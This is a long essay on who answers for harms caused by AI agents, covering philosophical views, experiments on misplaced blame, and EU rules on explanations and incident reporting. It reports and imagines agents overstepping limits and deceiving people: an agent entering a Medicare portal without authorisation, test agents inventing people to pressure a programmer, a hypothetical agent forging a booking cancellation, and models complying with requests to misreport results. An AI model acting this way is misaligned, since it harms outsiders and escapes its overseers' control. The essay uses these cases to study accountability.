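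Unlike strict liability, which makes people pay or accept punishment however careful they were, Kiener's account lets a driver escape blame by showing that he took proper care.

Kiener departs from the standard view, using David Shoemaker as his example of it. Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. As Kiener reports it, a harm reflects a person's judgement if he still endorses his reason for acting, or if it makes sense for him to look back at how he decided and change something. The lorry driver who hit a child had no reason for doing so that he could endorse, and he has nothing to change, so Shoemaker says he is not answerable.

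The two views may differ less over AI than over the lorry case. After almost any harm caused by an agent, its developers find something to change, as OpenAI did when it added an alarm for unexpected internet contact. If the change corrects a poor decision, the developers are also answerable under Shoemaker's test. If it only reflects something they could not have known before, the disagreement remains.

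### The next best thing

Kiener bases his defence of strict answerability on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. Suppose a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today but doesn't. Gardner argues that the reason persists, even if the father was justified in staying at home, and becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow, making it up to the children in some other way or at least apologising.

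The driver had a duty to guard against accidents, and an accident happened. Kiener argues that the next best thing the driver can do is answer to the parents for the death. By doing so, he recognises that he now has a moral connection with people who were strangers that morning. He also gives them something they can demand from him, which offsets their loss a little. If he called the death bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him, the parents would find that callous, and it would add insult to the harm they had already suffered. Kiener concludes that strict answerability best explains what the driver owes, though he says the argument is not conclusive.

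The hardest step to accept is applying Gardner's principle to the driver. Gardner was writing about people who do not do what they had reason to do. The driver did everything his duty required, and failed only in that his precautions did not achieve their purpose. Kiener acknowledges that he is reading "non-conformity" differently, but a critic could say that Gardner's principle doesn't apply.

Walking away might also be callous just because the driver owes the parents ordinary decency. A passenger in the cab would owe them the same, and he too would be callous if he shrugged off the death, though he has nothing to answer for. But ordinary decency doesn't explain why the parents would probably accept a kind word from the passenger and then ask to speak to the driver, or why they would not think the passenger could answer in his place.

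### The autonomous lorry

If software is driving the lorry, there is no driver to answer for the accident, so Kiener looks at the people who contributed to it, including software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and the user. He imagines cases involving Carol, who leads the engineering of a self-driving vehicle, and Dan, who operates or owns it. Their actions combine differently in each case, but neither is ever at fault.

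| How the crash comes about | Who is answerable | Kiener's reason |
|---|---|---|
| An anomaly in Carol's system and an unlucky combination of Dan's settings each make the vehicle accelerate, and either would have caused the crash alone | Both, fully | The presence of another cause excuses nobody |
| Carol's software speeds up when it mistakes a gap in fog for clear conditions, and Dan's fuel-saving tyres grip poorly on wet roads; the crash needs both | Both, perhaps to different degrees | Each contributed to a single outcome |
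| Dan's settings cause the crash, but a fault in Carol's backup system would have caused it otherwise | Dan only | Carol's fault never came into operation |

In the version where either cause would have been enough, Chockler and Halpern's formula would give Carol and Dan a causal score of one half each. Answerability is not divided this way. Kiener rejects the idea that responsibility is a pie whose slices shrink as more people join in. A person is either answerable or not, though her contribution can affect how strong her obligation to answer is and whom the victim should ask first.

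In the last version, Carol does not have to answer to the victim for the crash, but only because she was lucky. An investigator should still question her about the backup system, since it may cause the next crash.

The other half of Kiener's condition, the duty to guard against the harm, limits the list. The company that sold the electricity to charge the vehicle also contributed to the crash, but it had no duty to guard against road accidents. In Kiener's view, everyone who develops or uses the vehicle has that duty, along with duties specific to their role. For example, testers should try unusual conditions, and users should stay alert enough to take over.

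This half of the condition is harder to apply when the means is new, because the answer depends on how broadly one describes the kind of harm. The AISI staff whose test agents invented people to put pressure on a programmer surely had a duty to guard against harm to outsiders, but it is less obvious that they had a duty to guard against agents inventing people. Kiener's examples, such as hitting pedestrians or misdiagnosing patients, are broad, and he needs them to be. If the harm were described as narrowly as the event itself, nobody would have had a duty to guard against unforeseeable harms, and the gap would return.

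In the Medicare case, OpenAI's staff ran the agent and had a duty to keep it out of other people's systems. Under Kiener's condition, they would have owed Services Australia an answer even if nobody could have foreseen the agent's entry. But he describes an obligation to answer *when asked*, and Services Australia had noticed nothing, so cases like this also require a duty to tell people about the harm.

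### Too many people to ask

Kiener accepts that abundance creates its own problem. If a hundred people are answerable for a crash, holding all of them to account is impractical, and he thinks singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

The second half of this dilemma is easier than he suggests. He has already allowed that some people have stronger obligations to answer than others, so it would be fair to start with those whose obligations are strongest, or with whoever knows most about what happened. An organisation can also choose someone to answer for everybody, as OpenAI did with Jason Kwon. That is hardly unjust to the person chosen if it is part of his job, but the public may never hear from the engineers who made the relevant decisions.

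It helps to settle who must answer before anything goes wrong. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, discuss software that scores treatment options for breast cancer by learning from doctors' past decisions. If it contributes to a bad decision, the patient could seek an answer from its developers, the supplier, the hospital or her doctor, and each may assume that one of the others will give it. Bleher and Braun think that responsibility gaps arise when institutions manage this spread of responsibility badly. German hospitals already assign some of it in advance, with a head physician responsible for each department and the management responsible for staff and equipment. A company that uses agents could likewise name a person to answer for each one.

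### Taking responsibility on

In 2022, before he argued for abundance, Kiener assumed for the sake of argument that gaps exist and claimed that suitably placed people can close them by declaring themselves answerable. David Enoch had already made a similar suggestion about the lorry driver. In Enoch's view, the driver is not responsible just after the accident but can, and should, take responsibility for it.

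This reply accepts all five premises and adds that somebody can change the situation afterwards. People already have this kind of power when they make promises. A woman who promises to help a friend move house gives herself an obligation she did not have before, just by saying so. People can take on a duty to explain in the same way, but they can't make themselves blameworthy, because blame requires a fault and a declaration does not create one.

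Many people doubt that anyone can become responsible just by saying so. Kiener now thinks that strict answerability meets this objection, because someone who volunteers to answer was already answerable, along with many others. Volunteering makes it fair to question her in particular. That makes the proposal more plausible, but it still depends on someone volunteering, and those with the most to explain may be especially reluctant.

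### People in the lead

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that an automated car or weapon acts in collaboration with people, who lead the collaboration because they decide what the machine is for and can supervise, stop or change it. So he would look for the responsible people among those in charge of the collaboration. This denies premise 2, since someone can control a joint activity without controlling each step a partner takes, just as an editor can be in charge of a newspaper without writing every article in it.

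The reply works best when somebody is actually leading. The person who gives an agent a task may be unable to change how it works, and its developer may not know the task exists. Leadership is then divided, and an investigator must again ask what each of them could have done. Nobody was supervising the agent during the Medicare entry, though OpenAI could have arranged supervision.

### Whether the gap was ever special

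Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology has created no responsibility gap. According to Bleher and Braun, he points out that people often assign responsibility in complicated situations and to unusual subjects. For example, they hold pet owners responsible for damage their animals do, even when the owners had no direct control over the animal and could not have foreseen the harm. This counts against premise 1 because it shows that people do not always require control when they hold someone responsible.

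The example is convincing about who should pay for a chewed carpet but less so about blame, since people may expect a careful owner to replace the carpet without thinking any worse of her.

Oimann and Tollon trace Tigard's position to a deeper disagreement about what makes people responsible. Some philosophers think that facts about a person, such as how much control she had, determine whether she is responsible and whether other people's reactions to her are right. Others follow Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that people are responsible because of practices such as resentment and gratitude. Tigard is in this second group and thinks these practices are flexible enough to accommodate machines. Sparrow assumes that responsibility depends on facts about control, so more flexible practices would not reassure him.

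In the works they examined, Oimann and Tollon found nobody who believed in a responsibility gap and also thought that practices come first. This helps explain why the two sides rarely persuade each other. A follower of Strawson still needs some limit on how far practices determine who is responsible. If most adults began to resent toddlers for breaking things, that would not make the toddlers responsible. The usual answer is that a reaction must also be fitting, which brings back the question of whether it is fitting to blame someone for what she could not control.

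### One case under each view

Suppose that Nadia, who works for a charity, asks an agent to find a hall for a dinner on a particular Saturday. She chooses a model with a good record, tells it to deal honestly with everyone and reads its messages for the first day. No hall is free. The agent writes to one of them in the name of a couple who have booked it for their wedding, cancels their booking and reserves the hall for Nadia. The couple find out a week before the wedding. Assume that nobody had ever known a model to do such a thing, and that neither Nadia nor the developer had reason to expect it. (Since the British test, few developers could honestly say so.)

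None of these philosophers discusses such a case, so the table applies their general positions to it.

| Position | Premise it denies | Who must explain | Who must apologise | Who must repair the harm | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | None | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, until society finds a new rule | Nobody |
| Kiener, strict answerability | 1, for answering | Nadia and the developer's staff who contributed | The same people, at least by acknowledging their part | Not settled by answerability alone | Nobody, unless the answers reveal a fault |
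| Taking responsibility on | None | Whoever steps forward | The same person | Not settled by the declaration | Nobody |
| Nyholm | 2 | Whoever leads, probably Nadia and the developer | The same people | Probably the same people | Only someone who led badly |
| Tigard | 1 | Whoever existing practice picks out | The same people | Perhaps Nadia, as a pet owner would | Anyone towards whom resentment is fitting |

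Sparrow is missing because he defends premise 4 only for killing in war. Shoemaker would ask whether the forged message reflects anything in Nadia's judgement, and on these facts it seems not to.

The positions agree most about blame, since none of them gives the couple a good reason to blame Nadia. They differ over whether she may say "that was the software" and offer no further answer. Matthias gives no reason why she shouldn't, but Kiener thinks doing so would wrong the couple a second time.

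Nadia should also give the hall back. She doesn't need a theory of responsibility to see this, any more than someone who took the wrong coat home from a party needs one to see that they should return it. If the hall had burned down in the meantime, repair would be a much harder question, and strict answerability would not determine who should pay.

### What an answer does not provide

If Nadia and the developer answer fully, the couple may learn that everyone took care. They would then have their answer without finding anybody who deserves blame. Kiener thinks this may be enough. Once there is a fair and workable system for making people answer, he sees no clear need for blame as well, unless the answers reveal a fault. He thus denies premise 4, and he challenges those who believe in the gap to say what else is missing.

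One thing that may be missing is somebody to punish. Oimann and Tollon describe John Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap", in which people want someone to blame and punish but nobody is a suitable target. Steven Kraaijeveld replies, surely rightly, that such feelings can't justify blaming anyone. But the couple might have a better complaint. If a human assistant had forged the message, they could resent him, and he could admit that he had wronged them. Instead, somebody's software deceived them, and the only people who can apologise did not deceive anyone. Kiener's account gives them someone to talk to, but not someone who deceived them and can admit it.

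The couple may also get an answer without learning why the agent forged the message. Kiener says that an answerable person need not be able to give a detailed report of what happened. Nadia can truthfully tell the couple what she asked for and what precautions she took without knowing why the agent wrote in their name. To find that out, somebody has to examine the trace and test the possible causes.

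The couple also depend on other people to show that everyone was careful. The developer holds the evidence about the model's testing, and it would rather be found answerable than blameworthy. If the inquiry stops at the developer's own account of its precautions, the developer may escape blame it deserves. Strict answerability is a sensible place for an investigation to start, but someone independent has to judge the answers.

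People who owe an answer may still not give one. The Irish Times (2023) reported that Matthias, nearly twenty years after his paper, thought closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. This problem is more about power than about control over learning machines, and it would remain even if every philosopher accepted Kiener's argument.

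In rare cases, there may be nobody left to answer for what a system did. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They suggest treating it as maritime law treats a ship whose owner is out of reach. A court can seize and sell the ship to pay a claim, and nobody has to believe the ship is conscious. A court could similarly seize an agent's funds or shut down its software. If such an agent had cancelled the wedding booking, the couple might get their money back, but there would be nobody to explain or apologise to them.

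## How people misplace blame when a machine carries out the task

Blame for a harm should depend on what each person controlled and what they could have foreseen. In practice it also depends on who was nearest, how independent the machine seemed and how the goal setter worded the request. An investigator who knows about these influences can watch for them in other people's accounts and in her own first impression.

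### Getting a dishonest result without asking for one

A person who sets a machine's goal can profit from cheating that she never explicitly requested. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, measured how readily people do this. Each participant watched the same ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. An honest report paid 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes paid 60.

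In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it for them. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote rules stating which number to report for each face of the die. Others chose whether to train it on past reports that were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. The rest set a goal on a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

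| Who or what reported the rolls | What a cheat had to do | Share who were honest | Share who cheated, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report a false number | 95% | 5% |
| A program following rules | Write down the false number to report | About 75% | About 25% |
| A program trained on examples | Choose a set of inflated reports | About 50% | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | Turn the dial away from accuracy | About 15% | About 85% |

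A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants report for themselves if they preferred. About half delegated anyway, and their honesty was much the same as in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues think that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that giving a program examples or goals lets them cheat without spelling out the lie. They had not expected honesty to fall when people wrote rules, since a rule states the lie in full, but apparently having a program deliver the lie made lying easier.

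The 85% figure is probably too high. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so people who set the dial at random would have counted as cheats about 86% of the time. Some participants may have chosen a middle position because it seemed a sensible compromise. But the main results held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, so the wording of a request seems to matter. The sums were tiny, and only the researchers lost money.

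Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a language model. Participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked for more of it from the machine. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time. But many of the 975 human agents reported honestly instead, although they were paid to follow instructions.

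The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had an agent declare their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. This time participants did ask for slightly more cheating from machines, intending them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents. Across the two games, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40% of the requests for full cheating, while the models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game.

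General reminders about honesty did little to stop the three newer models from misreporting rolls in the die game. The most effective safeguard was an outright ban on misreporting them, added to the end of the user's instructions. All four models are well out of date, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to how current agents behave. The results about people should hold for longer, because they depend on how someone can phrase a request rather than on which model receives it.

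Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made people behave better in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. People also delegated selfish choices to other humans before they had machines to do it. In an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, which the paper describes, people choosing a human to divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give the least away.

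These experiments give an investigator a reason to look beyond an instruction's wording. Suppose a manager tells an agent to cut refunds by a third, and the agent starts falsely telling customers that their warranties have expired. Her instruction doesn't mention lying, but she may have left the method open because she didn't want to know it. Or she may have trusted the agent to find an honest one, as most people who set goals presumably do. Her response when refunds fell is better evidence than her wording. If she saw the messages and let them continue, she can hardly blame the software.

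### Whether a machine shields the person who used it

The manager might still escape blame if onlookers are more lenient when a machine carries out the task. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), an experiment by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, tested whether people punish someone less for a bad outcome if she delegated the task to a machine instead of a person. Its subtitle gives the conclusion that artificial agents "may help to evade punishment".

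Some leniency would be fair if the delegator could foresee less of what a machine would do than of what a human assistant would do, but it would be a mistake if she knew just as much about both. Such mistaken leniency would also reward the behaviour that Köbis and colleagues observed, because a person who left the method vague would profit from the cheating and then be punished less for it.

People also shift blame to a machine when it seems to act independently. In *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds had people work with a robot that was either more or less autonomous and did or did not explain its behaviour. People blamed the more autonomous robot more, and blamed themselves and the other participants less. When the robot explained itself, they blamed the other participants less, but did not blame the robot any less.

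The first shift is partly reasonable, since a co-worker has less control over a robot that chooses its own actions. But somebody designed the robot to choose them, and that person's share of the blame shouldn't shrink along with the co-worker's. The second shift suggests that an explanation can clear bystanders who would otherwise be suspected. Both results come from a laboratory experiment that used a robot far simpler than current agents and involved no serious harm.

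Describing a robot as autonomous may be enough to make people blame it more. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, summarise an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which people read about robots that had contributed to a failure. People blamed the robot about as much as they blamed the surroundings when it was portrayed as non-autonomous, and almost as much as they blamed the human involved when it was portrayed as autonomous. But in a game studied by Miyake and colleagues, people held partners more responsible for failure when those partners seemed to have less agency.

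If Furlough's result is right, a company could reduce the blame it receives by stressing how independent its product is. The Australian government stressed the Medicare agent's independence when it called the agent "rogue", presumably without meaning to help OpenAI. The word suggests that the agent had escaped OpenAI's control, but OpenAI's staff had started the run and given the agent internet access.

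The philosopher Dina Babushkina calls blaming a robot scapegoating, because it redirects anger from the people who caused a harm to something that cannot have wronged anyone. Stedtler and Leventi agree that it makes the responsible people harder to find, but they doubt that telling users not to blame robots would help, since people react before they think.

### The nearest human

In other cases people shift blame the opposite way, from the machine to a person beside it. Awad and colleagues showed this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020) by asking people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and either could be a human or a machine.

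When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine, as they should if blame depends on control and foresight. But in some stories, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both were at fault. When one of these drivers was human and the other a machine, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have for the same mistake.

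Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to defects in automated cars, and that juries might be a bad way to set safety standards for them. Their participants read short stories in which the facts were certain. Jurors hear days of evidence, some of it from engineers, which could weaken or strengthen the bias.

A machine protects some people from blame and exposes others to more of it, possibly because some are closer to the harm than others. The driver is in the car when it hits the pedestrian, so it is easy to imagine him braking. The person who delegates a task is usually somewhere else by the time the harm occurs, so it is harder to picture when she should have acted. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly, but it fits a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish found in real accidents.

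When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. Elish called this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but an operator who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations behind it.

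One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic between Rio de Janeiro and Paris in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed. The autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and with unreliable readings. One of them pulled the nose up, the wings lost lift, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off.

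Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' errors, which were serious. A crew that recognised the stall early enough could probably have recovered. But the pilots had control for only a few minutes, and years of flying with reliable automation had given them little practice for this. The stall warning also misled them. It stopped when the measured speed dropped very low, and sounded again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The airline and the manufacturer, by contrast, had known for some time that ice could block sensors of that type. Anyone who assigns blame by control and foresight has to consider all of this, not only the pilots' errors at the end.

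The same thing can happen in an office, with much less at stake. Entrepreneur describes an American electronics company where a marketing employee used AI to set and post prices. A mistake in the employee's prompt put a flagship device on sale at 85% off for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered one. The employee is the obvious person to blame for the prompt, but somebody else had presumably decided to let the system publish prices with no minimum and no check by a second person.

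### Whom companies expect to blame

In the Wharton survey published as *The Adaptive Advantage*, business leaders divided the blame for a serious AI mistake about evenly among the employee, the employee's manager and the risk team. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) lists Jeremy Korst, Stefano Puntoni and Prasanna Tambe as the survey report's leaders and 13 October as its publication date. The full sample was 1,416 leaders and employees of American companies, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026).

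Press coverage gives only rounded shares for the blame question. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese report that draws on Bloomberg's coverage, also quotes Korst as saying that the senior leaders he asked had most often never considered who was accountable.

The split suggests that people choose a culprit by job title when they have no facts to go on. It doesn't prove that anyone was wrong, because the right answer may differ between companies, and even between two mistakes in one company. Báo Hà Tĩnh also reports that 48% of the managers let AI do work only if a person approves it first, 35% use it for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act on its own with monitoring or spot checks. In most of these companies, then, some employee's approval will be on record when a mistake comes to light. That employee could easily become the crumple zone, even if she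 had 30 seconds to check a document that would have taken an hour to read.

Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,001 senior IT decision-makers at large American organisations. Three in four thought that IT leaders would be held responsible if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer, more than twice the share who expected the vendor to be blamed. Nearly a quarter thought they would lose their job over a serious public incident. Yet six in ten agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use at their organisation.

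Workato, which commissioned the survey, sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits if IT managers are worried. The respondents were also predicting whether they would be blamed, and they may be too pessimistic. Still, if they are right, many companies will hold someone responsible for a system that person didn't choose and may not have known about. More than a third also said that their organisation would try to deal with a serious incident quietly, in which case outsiders couldn't blame anyone.

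Calling the software an employee may make people more likely to misplace blame. Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues gave managers 20 minutes to review five business documents containing deliberate errors. They attributed the documents to an AI tool for one group, an "AI employee" called Alex-3 for another, and a human colleague called Alex for a third. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) presents the result as a warning and quotes one manager saying of an agent, "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

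The result is weaker than that headline. According to HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, the label made no statistically significant difference across the 813 managers analysed. But managers whose companies already put AI agents on the organisation chart found 17% fewer errors when the documents were labelled as coming from an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool", and more often asked for somebody else to check the work. Wiles and colleagues compare this to a game of hot potato. In the wider survey, 23% of managers worked at such companies. If the same share applied in the experiment, this finding rests on about 190 people divided among three labels, so it needs repeating.

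### Who gets blamed among the humans

Stedtler and Leventi add that blame may fall unevenly on the people around a machine. Their paper is a philosophical argument that draws on other researchers' experiments rather than new ones. They start from Strawson's account of responsibility and point out that reactions such as resentment can reflect social expectations as well as moral ones. If people expect women to be helpful, they may resent a woman for not helping in a situation where they wouldn't expect a man to help.

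Stedtler and Leventi predict that if a man and a woman both walk past a delivery robot stuck at a kerb, observers will be more inclined to blame the woman. They expect observers to see care as her job, and to see help from the man as something extra that deserves praise. Neither passer-by designed the robot or sent it out, and if it relies on strangers to rescue it, that is a result of its owner's planning.

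The experiments Stedtler and Leventi cite make the prediction plausible but don't test it. In one, men liked male robots that refused a morally questionable order, but not female ones. In another, men preferred apologetic voice assistants with female voices to those with male voices. But another experiment found no link between people's trust in a robot and whether its apparent sex matched the stereotype for its job. All of these measured how people felt about machines, while the prediction is about how they will judge other people. Stedtler and Leventi call for experiments that would test it.

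They also point to two biases that are not specific to robots. People tend to credit many people for a good result but blame only a few for a bad one. And once they know how something turned out, they overestimate how predictable it was. Both biases can distort an inquiry into an AI agent. For example, a team of thirty may be praised for launching the agent, but after an accident, people ask how the one engineer on duty could have missed the signs.

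### Explanations that point to the right person

Some of these errors come from missing information, which a good explanation can supply. In Omeiza's study of self-driving cars, contrastive explanations helped people assign accountability for collisions and near misses but did not significantly improve their understanding.

That combination makes sense if asking why a machine did one thing and not another shows where the decisive choice was. Suppose a car hits a cyclist, and someone asks why it braked when it did and not two seconds earlier. If a parked van hid the cyclist, the software looks less at fault. If the software had classified her as a road sign, the next questions are for the developer. If the car had warned its safety driver while he was watching a film, the next questions are for him. A listener can understand any of these answers without knowing how the car works. A general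 statement that the car "detected an obstacle and applied the brakes" would be true in all three cases, so it wouldn't help the listener work out who was responsible.

The benefit depends on the explanation being faithful. A false answer to a contrastive question would lead people to blame the wrong person more confidently than a vague answer would. Researchers can score people's judgements about an invented collision because they wrote the facts. After a real collision, the parties will dispute the facts, and often one of them will have supplied the explanation.

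Stedtler and Leventi cite work by Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle showing that people revise their blame when they receive new evidence. Bias could return when people felt less need to justify their judgement, for instance when judging someone outside their own group. An investigator could therefore have everyone on her team write down the evidence for each person they blame.

### Checks for an investigator

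The checks in the table are inferences from these results. None of the studies tested whether using them makes blame more accurate.

| Possible error | Where it comes from | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Excusing the goal setter because her instruction contains nothing dishonest | Köbis and colleagues | Ask whether she could have limited the means, what she gained, and what she did once she saw the results |
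| Going easier on someone because a machine did the work | Feier, Gogoll and Uhl | Imagine that she had given a human contractor the same task, access and supervision |
| Blaming the person at the controls for a fault they shared with the machine | Awad and colleagues; Elish | Write down how long that person had to act, what they could see, and who decided that they would be the safeguard |
| Blaming the machine because it sounds independent | Kim and Hinds; Furlough and colleagues | Rewrite the account without words such as "rogue", "employee" or "decided" |
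| Choosing a culprit by job title | The Wharton survey | List everyone who could have changed or stopped the system before naming anyone |
| Expecting more of some people because of who they are | Stedtler and Leventi, as a prediction | Change the person's sex or status in the account and read it again |
| Treating the harm as obvious in advance | Research on hindsight | Judge each person only on what they knew, or should have found out, beforehand |

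Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, told ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)* that accountability "follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake", a rule that covers several rows. It is a useful correction to the crumple zone, but an investigator who applied it mechanically could make the opposite error and excuse everybody near the accident, even a safety driver watching a film, who doesn't own the process either. Wilczek allows for this, since she also holds an employee who reviews a single case responsible for the decision that he is really able to make.

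The contractor test also needs care. It helps an investigator see that using software to do the work doesn't reduce the goal setter's part in it. But a human contractor might have refused, as many of the human agents did when Köbis and colleagues' participants asked them to cheat. A goal setter who replaces people with a machine loses that protection, so she has more reason to set limits and check how the work was done.

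## What the law requires: explanations, incident reports and liability

Few people have a legal right to know why an autonomous system did something, and legislators have written little specifically about agents. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) found no framework dedicated to agents in the European Union or the United States. The only one they knew of was Singapore's, released in January 2026. Lawyers therefore have to apply rules made for credit scores, faulty goods, hackers and disobedient employees.

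### The logic of an automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them, but only if those decisions are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of a poor result in an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not explaining the check properly, but it was unclear what information Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose. A court in Vienna referred that question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, which answered it nearly three years later in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025).

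The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, since few customers could follow it. The judges suggested that a company could instead tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

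The words "actually applied" may rule out methods such as LIME, because the formula LIME fits to Steve's case is not the procedure the bank used to refuse him a loan. But the bank could rerun its real system with a higher income and tell Steve what happened. That would be a true statement about the system even if nobody understood how it worked, and the judges' suggestion seems to allow it. The judges did not consider systems that can give different answers to the same question, such as language models.

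A company can't decide alone what to withhold to protect its trade secrets. It has to go to an authority or court, which weighs its interests against the customer's, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). An Austrian provision had generally let companies refuse access if granting it would endanger a trade secret. The EU's top court also ruled on that provision, which datenschutz notizen describes as illegal under EU law.

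The right can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The Court had already ruled in its SCHUFA case that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it, according to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox. By the same reasoning, if Herbert rejects whoever his program ranks low, the ranking is probably the decision, and April can ask how the program arrived at it. The answer need not show that the ranking was fair. To challenge its fairness, she would have to use a separate right under the GDPR to contest the decision and have a person look at it.

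### A second right with an unclear start

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would help April even if Herbert had thought hard about her application. It lets people ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the conditions:

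- The deployer based the decision on the output of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, other than those for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.
- The person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already gives them this right.

The list includes employment and, as the leasing industry's association Leaseurope notes, credit checks on individuals. The GDPR takes priority wherever it already gives the same right, because of the last condition. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect.

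It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet, because it depends on rules for classifying systems as high-risk that do not yet apply. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, a date left unchanged by the Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July. But the Omnibus postponed the classification rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

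Another amended article weakens the right further. For high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin, the Act binds operators only if the systems' design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. On this wording, a bank that installs a scoring program in 2026 and never redesigns it may never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The courts will have to decide how these provisions fit together, and someone a bank turned down in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR.

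Neither right would have helped Services Australia, even if it had been a European agency, because both concern decisions about a person and the agent had made no such decision.

### Reporting an incident

A duty to report is more useful than a right to an explanation when the people affected haven't noticed anything, as with the Medicare entry. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the regulator in the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

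Under *Article 73*, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The deadlines are shorter for deaths and the most serious disruptions. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Until it has told the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could make the causes harder to establish.

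The European Commission's *Article 73* page, which shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, places this duty outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, but the duty has the same problem as Article 86 because it covers only high-risk systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the Omnibus, lists the Commission's final guidance on serious incidents as unpublished. Industrial robots are treated differently because the Omnibus moves machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act applies most directly. The Commission must write matching requirements, including on incident reports, into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

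Since August 2025, a separate duty has applied to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice allows them five days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. By comparison, OpenAI wrote to Services Australia 29 days after its security team had written up the Medicare entry. The comparison is loose, because the portal was in Australia and the entry may not have been serious enough to count. The EU's reports also go to a regulator, so even a European agency in the same position might have had to wait for the regulator to tell it.

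### What Cruise left out

Late or incomplete disclosure can harm a company more than the incident itself, as Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, found in California. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

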